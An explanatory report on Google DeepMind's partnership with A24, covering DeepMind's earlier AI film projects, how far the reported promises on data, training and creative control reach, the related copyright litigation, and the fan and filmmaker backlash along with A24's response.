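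Hassabis and Aronofsky had known each other since 1999, when they both spoke at an arts centre in London. In a Financial Times interview, *Could AI make a Scorsese movie?*, Hassabis spoke of getting filmmakers' feedback, an aim also mentioned in the A24 announcement a year later. He gave a scientific reason for the work too: a model's videos show how much it has learned about gravity, light and liquids, which any AI system would need to know about to understand the physical world. Neither aim depends on the films making money, which may help explain why DeepMind assigned researchers to a short.

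### Making "Ancestra"

The first film, Eliza McNitt's *Ancestra*, premiered at the Tribeca Festival in New York on 13 June 2025. It runs for about eight minutes and tells the story of McNitt's birth with a hole in the heart, moving between a hospital delivery and images of cells, animals and outer space. The plan to use AI came before the story: "I was challenged to create an idea that could incorporate AI," McNitt said on a podcast, in Engadget's *Ancestra director Eliza McNitt defends AI as a creative tool*.

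DeepMind's own account of the production, *Behind “ANCESTRA”* (Mathewson, 2025), is the most detailed. It says that McNitt planned the live-action scenes with a storyboard artist, and a crew filmed them with actors. For other sequences, DeepMind's team used Gemini to write detailed descriptions of photographs that McNitt's father had taken on the day of the birth. The team used these descriptions as prompts for Imagen, a Google model that generates still images. They then animated the stills with Veo, using further text prompts to guide the movement.

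This was prompted generation, and for several shots it was not enough. The team found a different solution for each.

| Shot | What it required | What the team did |
|---|---|---|
| A baby in the womb | The same style in every view | Fine-tuned Imagen on reference pictures and animated the results with Veo |
| A journey through the body to the womb | An exact camera path | Moved a virtual camera through a 3D model of a body, then used Veo to copy the movement |
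| Holes closing, like the one in the baby's heart | The same motion in different shots | Gave Veo a video of the motion, with a text prompt for the new picture |
| The newborn at the delivery | A generated baby in live-action footage | Marked an area of the filmed shot, used Veo to add the baby there, and finished the shot with visual effects and colour grading |
| The inside of a hatching crocodile egg | Several complex textures in one picture | Combined several generated clips and stills with ordinary effects software |

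Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further on a small set of chosen examples so that it picks up their style or subject. The journey through the body is the shot most relevant to A24. A rough 3D version of a camera move is ordinary previsualisation, but here it also controlled the finished shot, so McNitt could choose the camera's path without describing it in words.

McNitt described a harder process in shots' *How Eliza McNitt and AI connected the intimate with the infinite*. The director said that early versions of Veo produced clips of no more than eight seconds, which made continuity difficult, and that the first images of space were too literal. One beautiful, usable image sometimes took 200 to 1,000 attempts. Because the schedule was too short, the team also had to abandon its original version of an ambitious sequence showing a line of mothers going back through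 time.

Mathewson writes that Veo helped the team produce high-quality scenes "in just a few minutes". Both accounts can be true if a few minutes is the time for one attempt and most attempts failed. At three minutes each, 200 attempts in sequence would take ten hours, and 1,000 would take fifty. Computers can make many attempts at once, but someone still has to look through the results. McNitt also said the work "wasn't about controlling every frame" and welcomed some of the surprises. A director with a fixed idea of a scene might have found the process frustrating.

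More than 200 people with traditional film jobs worked on *Ancestra*, alongside DeepMind's team. Aronofsky told the Financial Times that the crew was almost as big as a normal feature's because the tools were new. The credits published by *shots* list Google under editing and post-production, and name Hassabis as one of the executive producers.

At a talk reviewed in David Reviews' *Ciclope 2025 Ancestra*, McNitt said that AI "did not replace anyone's job". The size of the crew makes this believable for *Ancestra*, but a showcase for Google's technology is a poor guide to how an ordinary production would use it. Some sequences would have been complex and slow to make with conventional computer graphics, according to Mathewson, and effects artists earn their living from that kind of work.

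The reviews were mostly unfriendly. The writer for David Reviews called *Ancestra* a "technical feat" that clearly meant a lot to McNitt, but also "a flagrant plug" for Veo. Defector's *Darren Aronofsky’s AI Videos Are A Fitting Tribute To America, I Guess* compared it to a drug commercial. Other critics objected to the models themselves. Engadget's writer thought such tools could credibly be called "plagiaristic technology", and ScreenHub's *Progress or slop?* complained that much of the training data belongs to the artists the technology threatens to replace. ScreenHub nevertheless found that the film broke none of the AI rules that followed the 2023 Hollywood strikes.

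### "On This Day… 1776"

Primordial Soup's next public project was the web series *On This Day… 1776*, which began in January 2026 and dramatises events of the American Revolution in episodes of up to about five minutes. The company made it with DeepMind, the software company Salesforce and TIME Studios, which distributed it on *Time* magazine's YouTube channel. According to Dark Horizons' *Aronofsky’s AI Series “1776” Draws Backlash*, a team of writers wrote the scripts, a composer wrote an original score, and union actors voiced the characters. The series used generated figures instead of on-camera actors like those in *Ancestra*.

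Reviewers disliked the series even more than *Ancestra*. PetaPixel's *Darren Aronofsky Debuts AI-Generated Series on the American Revolution* (2026) found the characters generally well made but pointed out illegible text on a pamphlet and jarring cuts between very short clips. The short clips suggest the series' makers ran into the same limit as McNitt. Defector's critic noticed that King George III's lips moved at the wrong speed for the voice. Futurism's *Slop Begets Slop* quotes Angie Han of The Hollywood Reporter, who wrote that "slop is slop, no matter how it's gussied up". The most-watched video in the series, a 40-second trailer, had fewer than 250,000 views when Defector checked.

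The series is less informative than *Ancestra* about how DeepMind works with directors, because nobody has published a comparable account of what its researchers contributed. But it shows that combining a famous filmmaker, professional writers and Google's models doesn't guarantee a good result.

Primordial Soup still attracted investors. In July 2026, a month after the A24 announcement, it was seeking to raise $15 million by selling shares and had already sold just over $11 million worth, according to a regulatory filing reported in *Darren Aronofsky’s AI-Driven Studio Primordial Soup Seeks $15 Million* (Gonzalez, 2026). *Darren Aronofsky's Company That Makes Very Bad AI Movies* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the company also plans to make "branded content" and suggests that Aronofsky's name is a large part of its appeal to investors.

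### DeepMind's own animated film

The closest precedent for the A24 partnership is probably *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, an animated short that DeepMind made with professional animators and previewed at the Sundance Film Festival in January 2026. Its director, Connie He, who used to work at Pixar, drew the storyboards. The main character, Ada, can't sleep because of noise from the flat above and imagines wilder and wilder explanations for it.

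Google's *How animators and AI researchers made ‘Dear Upstairs Neighbors’* reports that the researchers first fine-tuned Veo and Imagen on paintings by the production designer, Yingzong Xin. Text prompts then produced a character who looked like Ada, but the movement was "random, uncontrolled, and often bizarre". The researchers could not specify in words the rhythm of sleepy fingers on a keyboard or the timing of a facial expression.

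The animators therefore made rough versions of the shots in their usual software, some in 2D and others in 3D. The models turned these into finished pictures in Xin's style, following the movement the animators had created. The researchers also built a way to change one part of a shot without regenerating the rest. When Ada's hair had the wrong outline in one shot, a researcher marked the area with a rough mask and used Veo to add a tuft there.

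This is close to what Belsky says A24 wants, since the artists decided on the composition and timing before a model produced the final image. But the film also relied heavily on researchers who could retrain a model or write new software when an animator ran into a problem. A director using a finished product would have no such team. *Dear Upstairs Neighbors* has been received more warmly than the Primordial Soup projects. No Film School's *Exploring the Hybrid AI and Animation Workflow Behind This Standout Short* praised it after it screened at Tribeca in 2026.

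At least one tool from the production quickly reached Google's customers. The researchers had used the artists' criticism to tune a Veo model that raises video to 4K resolution. When the film previewed, the model was already available in Flow, Google's AI filmmaking tool, and Google planned to release it to software developers the same month. If the A24 partnership follows this pattern, and the contract allows it, Google could soon sell other studios features developed with A24's staff.

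### "The Wizard of Oz" at the Sphere

Google's largest film project was for the Sphere, a cinema-like venue in Las Vegas with 17,600 seats and a curved screen of 160,000 square feet that wraps over and around the audience. Its owner, Sphere Entertainment, wanted to fill the screen with *The Wizard of Oz*, which MGM had filmed for an almost square frame in 1939. An earlier film that Aronofsky made for the Sphere had taken $44.5 million in one quarter, according to Pearl, so Sphere Entertainment already had evidence that films could sell tickets there.

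The new version opened on 28 August 2025. Bousquette (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal that AI had touched more than 90% of the film. Google's engineers used specially tuned versions of Gemini, Veo and Imagen for three tasks.

Super resolution made the picture sharper. The Sphere's screen is 16,000 by 16,000 pixels, and the old frames held far less detail. Steven Hickson of DeepMind said that in some scenes the Scarecrow's nose was "like 10 pixels", according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Ordinary enlargement would turn those ten pixels into a blur. The model instead filled the gaps with plausible detail, so some of the texture on the screen is an informed guess.

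Outpainting extended the picture beyond the original frame. It added scenery and completed characters whom the camera had cut off, for example at the waist.

Performance generation created action that no camera had recorded. In one Kansas scene, Dorothy, Auntie Em and Miss Gulch are on screen, while Uncle Henry is in the room but out of shot. Engadget's *Google used AI to 'reconceptualize' The Wizard of Oz* explains that the wider picture would show him too. In another scene, the original cuts between the Scarecrow, the Tin Man and Dorothy, who is hiding behind a tree. Google's *The AI magic behind Sphere’s upcoming 'The Wizard of Oz' experience* says that the Sphere version had to keep all three in view.

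This last technique changes the film most. Cuts direct the audience's attention, but when every character stays visible, viewers choose where to look. Characters who were originally out of frame, such as Uncle Henry, also need a performance for the whole scene. Victor Fleming, the credited director, and the main actors had all died and could not comment.

Warner Bros., which holds the rights to the film, clearly agreed to the alterations in general, but it is less clear who had the final say on individual shots. Bousquette reports that James Dolan, the head of Sphere Entertainment, made a deal with the studio and heard pitches from several AI companies before choosing Google. USC Viterbi's *Finding Home in Oz* (2025) lists Warner Bros.'s parent company among the participants in the project, which involved thousands of people. Warner Bros. also supplied production archives for training the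 models, according to Technology Magazine's *Google Cloud & The Sphere* (2025). By contrast, Google reportedly gets no access to A24's content library.

The project drew strong reactions before it opened. Android Authority's *I have seen Google's AI version of The Wizard of Oz* (2025) describes being "still in shock" after an April preview, and having even more to say as a film enthusiast than as a technology enthusiast. Before the end of 2025, Sphere Entertainment announced that the finished show had sold more than a million tickets.

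### Training programmes and other investments

Google has also paid to teach filmmakers about AI. Its best-documented gift went to the Sundance Institute, a non-profit that supports independent film. In January 2026, Google's philanthropic arm, Google.org, gave the institute $2 million towards training more than 100,000 artists (Lane, 2026, *Building a community-led future for AI in film with Sundance Institute*). That is less than $20 per artist, enough for an online course but not for much individual teaching. The plans include a free curriculum, a fellowship for technical experiments and scholarships for Google's own courses.

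Michelle Satter of the Sundance Institute calls the three-year programme "product-agnostic" in *Centering the Artist*, and says it will help artists decide whether to use AI at all. The Ankler's *USC to NYU* describes it more sceptically, as an attempt to form filmmakers' habits early while unions are negotiating against the tools. Commentators suspect the same motive at A24. The scholarships make that suspicion somewhat more plausible, though a free course is a weak way to lock anyone into a product. The Ankler groups Google with Adobe and the AI video company Runway as funders of AI in film education. According to No Film School's *The AI Arms Race Hits Film School*, however, Adobe backed a new institute at the University of Southern California and Runway supplied video-generation credits to New York University, while Google's money went to Sundance.

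Google supports short films through two other programmes. In Flow Sessions, it gives a group of filmmakers mentoring and unlimited use of Flow. AI on Screen, which it runs with the management company Range Media Partners, funds films about AI that do not use AI to make their images. The programme's first film, *Sweetwater*, is about preserving a loved one's memory digitally.

Before A24, Google had also invested in Promise, a studio built around generative AI that launched in November 2024. Google's AI Futures Fund made the investment in May 2025. The fund's director, Jonathan Silber, praised Promise's work with Gemini and Veo and called the arrangement a "partnership" (Tubefilter, 2025). Glamsham's description of the A24 deal as DeepMind's first known partnership with an entire studio therefore needs some qualification. A24 seems to be the first established studio to give Google an equity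 stake and also work with it on research.

### What is different at A24

DeepMind helped make a particular film, *Ancestra*, and Google supplied a client with technology for the Sphere. A24 has not named a film for its partnership, and Google's equity stake could gain value from the studio's ordinary successes even if the research produces nothing useful. Google also invested in Promise, but Promise was already committed to making films with generative AI. A24 has a large business that doesn't depend on generative AI, and its directors can refuse to use the tools.

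A24 describes a different kind of work from Google's earlier film projects. *Google and A24's AI Partnership Announcement Is Not Going Down Well* (Howard, 2026) reported that Belsky's promise that the tools will not resemble prompted generation became the company's main defence in the first days of criticism. An AI storyboard could influence every shot in a film without any generated image appearing on screen. Viewers could judge *Ancestra* and *On This Day… 1776* by watching them, but they could not easily tell whether a storyboard tool had helped or harmed a film, and would have to rely on the director and crew. On both *Ancestra* and *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, DeepMind's researchers worked alongside people who drew the storyboards themselves, so A24 Labs is trying to automate a task that those productions left to artists.

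## What do the promises on data and creative control cover?

Anyone worried about how the partnership will treat A24's films and filmmakers has to rely on promises. Most of these reached the public through reporters, whose articles word them differently, and some of the differences change what a promise covers.

### The content library and A24's data

The most repeated assurance is that Google gets no access to A24's films. Howard quotes Variety's statement that the deal "does not give Google access to A24's content library or its ...". Knapp mentions only the library, while The Next Web refers to A24's "existing film and television library or its content data".

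In all three versions, A24 doesn't have to hand over its finished films, but the versions differ on everything else. "Its data" could include scripts, budgets, audience research and records of how filmmakers use a tool. "Content data" more naturally means material belonging to particular films, such as unused footage or effects files. Knapp's version doesn't settle whether any of this is covered. The word "existing" also leaves a gap, because a film A24 finishes in 2027 was not in its library in June 2026. The contract may define the library to include later titles, but no report says so.

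Denying Google access to A24's films also doesn't ban it from training on them. The Next Web concludes that Google "cannot train models on the studio's catalogue", which goes further than the reported term. Even if A24 supplies no films, Google could have copies from elsewhere, and only a separate clause would stop it from using them. Gizmodo's *Indie Darling A24 Takes $75 million From Google for ‘AI Research’* similarly notes that copyrighted material often ends up in training data anyway.

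The closest thing to a ban comes from the unnamed source who told Rooprai and Chmielewski that this was "not an intellectual property or data-training deal". That can't be literally true of intellectual property, since two companies that develop software together have to settle who owns it. The source probably meant that A24 was not licensing its films or characters. The source may have been just as imprecise about data training, since a deal with another main purpose can still let DeepMind learn from what filmmakers do with its tools.

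### Turning A24's films into generative tools

A24 spokesperson Sophia Shin gave WIRED a related assurance. Shopifreaks' *A24 defends its Google DeepMind AI partnership after fan backlash* (2026) paraphrases it as "no plans to turn A24's existing IP into GenAI tools". IP (intellectual property) here means the films, characters and stories that A24 owns. An app that let fans generate their own scenes in the world of *Backrooms* would clearly go against the assurance. A video model trained on A24's catalogue, similar to the one No Film School says Lionsgate developed with the AI company Runway, presumably would too.

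This assurance carries more weight than the others on data because a named spokesperson gave it. But it describes only A24's current plans, which the studio could change without breaking its word. It again covers only existing films. It also applies only to what A24 will make, so it doesn't cover what DeepMind may learn while helping to make something else.

### Nonexclusivity and the freedom to refuse

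The nonexclusive term does not protect A24's data, although The Next Web mentions both in the same sentence. DeepMind could even take what it learns from A24's filmmakers to other studios, unless a confidentiality clause prevents it.

For an individual director, the right to refuse the tools matters more. mxdwn Movies' *A24 Gives Explanation For Research Partnership With Google's AI Unit* (2026) reports that there is "no directive for filmmakers to use the AI tools", but does not say who gave this assurance. Directors could still come under pressure to use them. If a producer's budget assumes that an AI tool will shorten the planning, a director making a first feature may find it hard to refuse. It is also unclear whether a director who refuses can stop the producer or the production designer from putting the script into the software.

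### Whose creative control?

Belsky promised uses of AI that "preserve creative control", without specifying whose. Rooprai and Chmielewski's source said filmmakers would keep it. According to Shopifreaks, A24 says it and its filmmakers will keep control. nss magazine's *Will A24 movies now be made with AI*, drawing on The Hollywood Reporter, refers to "the full creative control of human authors".

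The difference is important when a studio and a director disagree. If a director wants to keep a twelve-minute scene and A24 wants it cut to five, they cannot both have full control. The most sensible reading is that Google gets no say and that the division of power between A24 and its directors stays the same. That assurance matters because Google has just become a shareholder, but it gives directors no new rights.

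Belsky may also have been describing the software itself. A storyboard tool can offer precise control over lenses, faces and camera positions, as the better published systems do, but this does not determine who uses the controls. A producer could generate a cheaper, five-shot version of a scene and ask the director why the scene needs twelve. The tool would still offer creative control in Belsky's sense, but it would also give the producer a new way to challenge the director.

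### How feedback becomes data

The partnership could involve data other than finished films, and some of it would probably be more useful to DeepMind. The reported exclusion applies much more clearly to finished films than to this other data.

| Kind of data | Example | Does the reported exclusion cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Finished films and series | A scene from *Backrooms* | Yes |
| Material that filmmakers put into a tool | A script page, a costume sketch or a photograph of an actor | Probably, if "its data" has its broad meaning |
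| Prompts and corrections | A request to move a character, or a rejected panel | Unclear |
| Researchers' observations | A note that directors often reject panels in which characters look the wrong way | Probably not |

Suppose the director of the boat-shed scene is planning the shot of Ruth and Dennis standing over the broken mug. The software offers ten panels, all showing the pair side by side and facing the camera. The director rejects all ten and redraws one, putting Ruth in the doorway with her back to the viewer and Dennis small behind the workbench. The software now has a description of the shot, the ten rejected panels and the director's own version, even though A24 has handed over no film because the scene hasn't been shot yet.

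Engineers could fine-tune an image model on the new drawing and its description. They could also use the rejections. Pairing the new drawing with each rejected panel gives ten comparisons, and these can train a reward model, a second model that scores pictures by how much people are likely to prefer them. A common formula turns two scores, *a* and *b*, into the probability that a person prefers picture A to picture B:

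P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

If the reward model initially gives the director's drawing a score of 1 and a rejected panel a score of 2, the formula gives a 27% chance that the director prefers the drawing. The director did prefer it, so the engineers adjust the reward model to raise that probability. With scores of 2.5 for the drawing and 0.5 for the panel, it rises to 88%. The engineers then train the image model to produce pictures that the reward model scores highly.

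Ten comparisons from one shot would barely change a large model, and it might learn the wrong lesson, such as to favor doorways in general. Thousands of comparisons from many directors could teach it something about when two characters should share the frame and when putting distance between them works better for the story. Captioned pictures from the web contain little of this information because they rarely show what an artist tried and rejected.

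DeepMind could also benefit without storing any of the director's work. A researcher in the room might notice that the panels ignore the tension between the characters, and colleagues could then change how the software plans a shot. Google has already turned artists' criticism into a product, the 4K Veo model from *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*.

Google has called the feedback it expects from A24's artists "invaluable", and No Film School worries that filmmakers will be "training Google AI on all your work for free". "All your work" is an exaggeration if the library exclusion holds, but "for free" may be right for individual directors. Google's money went into A24, and nobody has reported payments to the people who give the feedback.

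The reports do not specify how DeepMind may use prompts and corrections. The contract could limit their use to tools for A24, let Google use them in any product, or require Google to delete them when a project ends. All three would fit the reported terms. DeepMind's researchers will almost certainly be free to use the general lessons they learn, because those are the stated point of the collaboration. It is much less certain that Google may train commercial models on the prompts and corrections themselves, so a director would have good reason to ask before uploading a script.

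### What had DeepMind's models already learned from?

The promises about A24's data do not apply to the data DeepMind used before the deal. Any tool A24 builds on Veo will rely on a model trained on other people's videos, even if A24 protects its own.

Google has published no full list of Veo's training data, but it has confirmed that the data includes YouTube videos. After CNBC reported on the practice in June 2025, TheWrap's *YouTube Videos Are Being Used to Train Google's AI 'Responsibly'* explained that Google trains both Gemini and Veo 3 on these videos and that uploaders cannot opt out. A YouTube spokesperson said, "We've always used YouTube content to make our products better", according to Net Influencer's *YouTube Confirms Google's Use Of Platform Videos For AI Training*. Google says it honours its agreements with particular creators and media companies and uses only a subset of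 YouTube's 20 billion videos, though even 1% would be 200 million.

Even if both companies keep the library promise, it offers less protection because Google could have trained Veo on YouTube videos without receiving any files under the new partnership. Kane Parsons published *Backrooms* videos on YouTube years before making the feature for A24, and A24 puts its trailers there. Nobody has shown that Google trained Veo on any of these, and it isn't public whether A24 has an agreement with YouTube that would prevent it.

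Google is relying on YouTube's terms of service to defend itself against a lawsuit over Lyria 3, its music generator. Independent musicians sued on 6 March 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *Google Becomes Indie Artists’ Fourth AI Music Copyright Target* (2026) reports their claim that Google used 44 million clips and 280,000 hours of music without permission. Google argues that uploaders gave it a broad licence that includes AI training, according to OECD's *Google Sued Over Alleged Unauthorized AI Training on YouTube Music* (2026). Google has not confirmed that it trained Lyria on YouTube uploads, and declined to comment when Net Influencer asked. It admits using YouTube to train Veo, so a similar case about video could start with whether the licence covers training.

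The licence argument doesn't cover film clips uploaded without the studio's permission, because uploaders can license only rights they hold. If a fan posts a scene from *Midsommar*, the fan's agreement with YouTube cannot give Google A24's permission to train on it, so Google would need another defence for that clip.

Authors and visual artists are suing Google in a separate case over the training of its generative models. At a hearing in San Jose on 20 February 2026, Judge Eumi Lee considered whether thousands of them could sue together. Bloomberg Law's *Google’s Vast Copyright Licenses Could Complicate AI Class Suit* (2026) explains that Google's many existing licences make this harder, because one decision may not fit all claimants if some licensed their work to Google and others didn't. The licences could therefore help Google defend against individual claims and prevent a large joint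 one.

Creators may learn little about their chances against Google from suits against other makers of video models. In February 2026 a YouTube creator sued Runway for allegedly using a downloading program to get around YouTube's copy protections, according to Bloomberg Law's *YouTube Creator Sues AI Video Generator Over Video Scraping* (2026). Law360's *YouTube Creators Say Amazon, OpenAI, Apple Scrape For AI* (2026) describes similar cases against those three companies in April. Google owns YouTube and doesn't need to get around its protections, so creators could win all of these cases without establishing that Google did anything wrong.

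Knapp writes that A24 will get access to DeepMind's "data", whereas other reports mention only its research and infrastructure. This may be loose wording. If it is accurate, A24 could find out what the models were trained on and tell its directors before they decide whether to use the models.

### Could Google alter A24's films?

The filmmaker and actress Justine Bateman made a more alarming prediction in a post on X quoted by Howard, telling A24's directors that they "should prepare to have your films altered against your wishes with this deal". She cited Google's work on *The Wizard of Oz* for the Sphere in Las Vegas, which she accused of putting corporate executives' faces into the crowd and "removing the director's focus choices". Her complaint about focus is fair, since the Sphere version keeps characters in view whom Victor Fleming had left out of shot.

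The reported terms do not give Google the right to change an A24 film in this way. Google would need access to the film, which the library exclusion prevents, and permission from the rights holder. A small stake in a studio does not give an investor control over its copyrights. The changes made for the Sphere also depended on the consent of the rights holder, Warner Bros.

A director who fears alterations therefore has more reason to worry about A24 than about Google. If A24 owns a film, it could hire Google or any effects company to change it, as it could before June 2026. The partnership may make such work easier because DeepMind's researchers already work beside A24's staff. The lack of access under the current agreement would not necessarily prevent the two companies from signing a separate contract for one film. If A24 only distributes a film in certain countries, the owner would normally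 have to agree to any changes.

Directors' main protection is final cut, the contractual right to decide which version of a film the studio releases. Established directors are more likely to have it than newcomers, and A24's contracts with its directors are private. Final cut may cover only the original cinema release, in which case it would not stop the studio from making a wider version for a venue like the Sphere years later. To prevent that, a director needs a clause covering later versions and changes made with AI.

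Without such a clause, American law gives directors little protection. It treats most studio films as works made for hire, which makes the company the legal author. A 1990 federal law lets painters and sculptors object to some distortions of their work, but it excludes films. French law protects directors more strongly. In 1991 France's highest civil court sided with the heirs of the director John Huston, who objected to a colourised version of *The Asphalt Jungle* on French television. An A24 director might therefore be able to block an altered version in France that American audiences could still see.

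Bateman's warning is a weak prediction about this deal, but it identifies a gap in many directors' rights. A24 also has a commercial reason not to exploit that gap, since directors who can choose their studio would be slow to return to one that altered their films without asking.

Final cut gives a director control over the finished film but normally no right to have it released. The Next Web points out that, days before the Google announcement, Amazon dropped its nearly finished film about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Amazon is a major investor in OpenAI and reportedly dropped the film because it portrayed the company unfavourably. Google's small stake in A24 would give Google little formal power over a film that criticised it, but A24 might still hesitate to release the film for fear of upsetting a partner whose researchers and computers it relied on.

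### Who could enforce the promises?

Google and A24 can enforce their contract against each other, but directors, storyboard artists and actors normally cannot enforce it unless it gives them rights. They can instead rely on similar terms if they have secured them in their own agreements. For example, a director whose contract with A24 forbids the studio from putting a script into an AI system could sue A24 for doing so, but has no comparable claim if the only assurance is a press report that filmmakers keep creative control.

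If Google trained a model on A24's films without permission, the copyright owner could sue. For many titles that would be A24, which now has Google as a shareholder and research partner and might prefer to settle quietly. A director who had signed away the copyright could not sue in its place.

Regulators would have little basis for acting. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead consumers, but it would need a clear public claim that turned out to be false. Google promised nothing about A24's data in its announcement. Shin's remark about A24's plans could have been true when Shin made it, and statements from unnamed sources do not bind either company.

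The companies could let outsiders check the promises without publishing the whole contract. They could release its definitions of "content library" and "data", and the clauses on what Google may do with scripts, prompts, rejected panels and researchers' notes. Outsiders would need to know whether Google may train models on this material, how long Google may keep it, and whether the limits continue after the partnership ends. A24 could also publish the standard terms it offers directors on refusing the tools and approving later changes to a film.

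Published clauses would show what Google had agreed to, but not whether it complied. To check compliance, an independent auditor would need the records of what filmmakers entered into the tools and the lists of data DeepMind used to train later models, and could then look for A24's material in those lists. A separate disclosure of the videos used to train Veo would show whether they already included A24's films.

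## Why did fans and filmmakers object, and how did A24 answer?

Fans were angry that A24 had made the deal at all, and few of the complaints that reporters quoted in June 2026 concerned the wording of the studio's promises. Many fans had objected to A24's earlier uses of AI, and news of the deal came about three weeks after Kane Parsons, the director of the studio's biggest hit, attacked generative AI in an interview.

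### Earlier disputes over AI

A24 markets its own name more than most studios do. Landymore observes in *A24 Fans in Meltdown After It Enters AI Partnership With Google* that fans see a new release as "an A24 movie", whoever directed it or stars in it. They buy the studio's merchandise, and some pay for AAA24, a membership that includes a ticket to every A24 release, according to the video game site Kotaku. Fans who pay partly for what A24 stands for have more reason than ordinary ticket buyers to feel let down when it acts out of character.

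In April 2024, A24 advertised Alex Garland's *Civil War* with AI-generated posters of American cities at war. One put Chicago's two Marina City towers, which stand side by side, on opposite sides of the river. The posters were unpopular, and a Kotaku writer now thinks they should have been fans' "first warning".

The next argument began in January 2025, when Dávid Jancsó, the editor of *The Brutalist*, disclosed that the filmmakers had used software from Respeecher to correct Adrien Brody's and Felicity Jones's Hungarian pronunciation. Brady Corbet, the director, replied that the performances were the actors' own and that the software had only refined some sounds in their Hungarian lines. A24 distributed the film in the United States but didn't make it, so the decision to use the software was the filmmakers'. This use of AI was also milder than the *Civil War* posters, which an illustrator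 could have painted, because Brody and Jones still acted every scene.

A24 had released *Heretic*, whose credits state that its makers used no generative AI. Fans remembered this when they learned about A24 Labs in 2025, and one of the angry posts in The Daily Dot's article contrasted the new group with the film. Another noted that Daniel Kwan, who co-directed *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, had urged the film industry to give up AI only a month earlier. A third predicted that A24 would "drive away their best talent by betting on AI". Nandan, an A24 executive, had presented the group as a safe way for filmmakers to try the technology, but this apparently reassured few of the people posting.

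A24 had therefore known the main arguments against it for many months before it announced the Google deal. Shortly before the deal, Martin Scorsese had also endorsed an AI company that offers storyboarding tools, which Landymore notes dismayed many film lovers.

### What Kane Parsons said, and when

Parsons made his remarks to The Australian before the deal was public. The Express Tribune covered the interview on 4 June, eighteen days before Google's announcement, in *'Backrooms' director Kane Parsons says AI 'defeats the purpose' of filmmaking* (2026).

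The fullest account is Bloody Disgusting's *‘Backrooms’ Director Kane Parsons Is No Fan of Generative AI*. Parsons said he would probably make generative AI "disappear forever" if he could, and that he gets no creative enjoyment from it. He called it "less like innovation than a symptom of a broader cultural and economic rot". Billboards and signs made with generative AI are already part of what people see every day, and he would like to examine that imagery in future projects without using AI to produce it.

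His career lends some support to these remarks. Parsons taught himself visual effects in Blender on what he described as "a fairly crummy laptop", according to Fortune (2026). Blender is free, and he had neither a film school education nor a studio when he started. Advocates of generative AI often argue that it will let people without money or connections make films. Parsons's example shows why his fans were unimpressed by this argument, though it doesn't refute it, because few beginners have his talent or patience.

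On 5 July, Fortune attributed the same sentences to an interview with Variety, which could easily make readers think Parsons had spoken again after the deal. A picture caption in Boardroom's *A24 Built Its Brand on Artists; Now It's Betting on AI* (2026) has him calling AI "genuinely harmful" to creativity, although in the interview he was talking about harmful consequences in general.

Parsons appears not to have commented on the Google deal since. He was due to appear on KQED public radio on 29 July, but the segment's title, *'Backrooms' Director Kane Parsons on Why San Jose is a Rich Setting* (2026), suggests a different subject. Reports of the protest also include no comment on the deal from Ari Aster, Celine Song, the Safdie brothers, Garland or Kwan. The only filmmaker they quote is Justine Bateman, who called the deal "quite disappointing" after the success of a "staunchly anti-AI"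 director and warned A24's directors that their films might be altered.

The directors' silence is hard to interpret. A director with a film in production at A24 has good reason to complain only in private, and one who likes the tools may stay quiet to avoid online abuse. Without public statements from A24's directors, fans cannot show that they oppose the partnership, and A24's side can cite only the unnamed sources who told Dotan that artists had asked for the tools.

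Not all filmmakers who have worked with A24 share Parsons's view. Paul Schrader, whose *First Reformed* A24 released, says he chose AI performers for *Three Guns at Dawn* because Black actors had turned down the parts, according to The Playlist's *Paul Schrader Says He Turned To AI Because “No Black Actors Wanted* (2026). His decision was unrelated to Google's investment and goes much further than anything A24 has proposed.

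### The reaction in late June

The protest began within hours of the announcement on 22 June. According to Dotan, one viral post on X read "Rest in Peace A24 2012-2026." An artist quoted by Howard wrote to the studio, "You guys are doing just fine, you don't need google money." Another person called it "insane" that A24 would push AI after the marketing for *Backrooms* had emphasized Blender and how anyone could use it.

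Members of Reddit's A24 forum posted about cancelling their AAA24 memberships, and Kotaku found several such posts from a 24-hour period. *A24 fans respond to Google's $75 million investment* (Sundberg and Kim, 2026), published three days after the announcement, described a large discussion thread about the deal and screenshots of cancellations by dedicated fans. Neither article gives the number of cancellations. A screenshot is reasonable evidence that one person cancelled, but not of how many others did or how many later rejoined.

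The petition *End A24's partnership with Google to Develop AI tools* (2026) appeared on Change.org on the day of the announcement and had 397 signatures by 6 August, over six weeks later. That is a tiny number for a studio whose latest film had sold millions of tickets. Many angry fans may never have seen the petition, and those with A24 memberships could protest more directly by cancelling their memberships. Still, the low count suggests that the anger was concentrated among a fairly small group of very committed people, or that it faded quickly.

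### How well did A24 answer the objections?

A24's main reply was Sophia Shin's statement to WIRED, four days after the announcement. Belsky had already given an assurance, when the news broke, that the tools would not resemble prompted generation. Shin defended the partnership, saying "We'd rather have a seat at the table than on ..." and offered no changes to it. She described a research project in which A24 would have "an active hand" and artists would have a voice.

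Many of the posts in effect accused A24 of betrayal. Fans believed that A24 stood for directors with a personal vision, and thought a partnership with one of the largest AI developers contradicted that. Shin answered this most directly, saying that A24 does not take its relationship with its audience for granted and that artists would otherwise have tools "handed to them". Shin's argument depends on Google and its rivals building filmmaking tools whatever A24 does. They almost certainly will, since Google had released several versions of Veo before the partnership began.

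Will Schube, who wrote Boardroom's article, disputes that refusing to work with AI companies would leave a studio on the sidelines. He argues that it would be "on the field, defending cinema and filmmakers", with its fans behind it. A refusal by A24 would have had some effect, because other studios watch what it does and directors who dislike AI would have had an obvious place to take their films. But it would have had little influence on how DeepMind's models work. Whether refusing or partnering would help artists more depends on how much say A24 has inside the partnership.

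The two companies describe A24's influence over the tools differently. Shin spoke of A24 wanting to "dictate" the tools, while Google wrote only that A24 and its filmmakers "can help shape" new technology. Suppose A24's directors asked for a storyboard tool that arranges simple 3D figures and never produces a finished picture. Google might prefer one that draws polished panels, because more of its customers would pay for it. No reported term would let A24 insist on its version, so Google's wording is probably closer to the truth. Even in Shin's description, A24 would dictate the tools and the artists would only have a voice.

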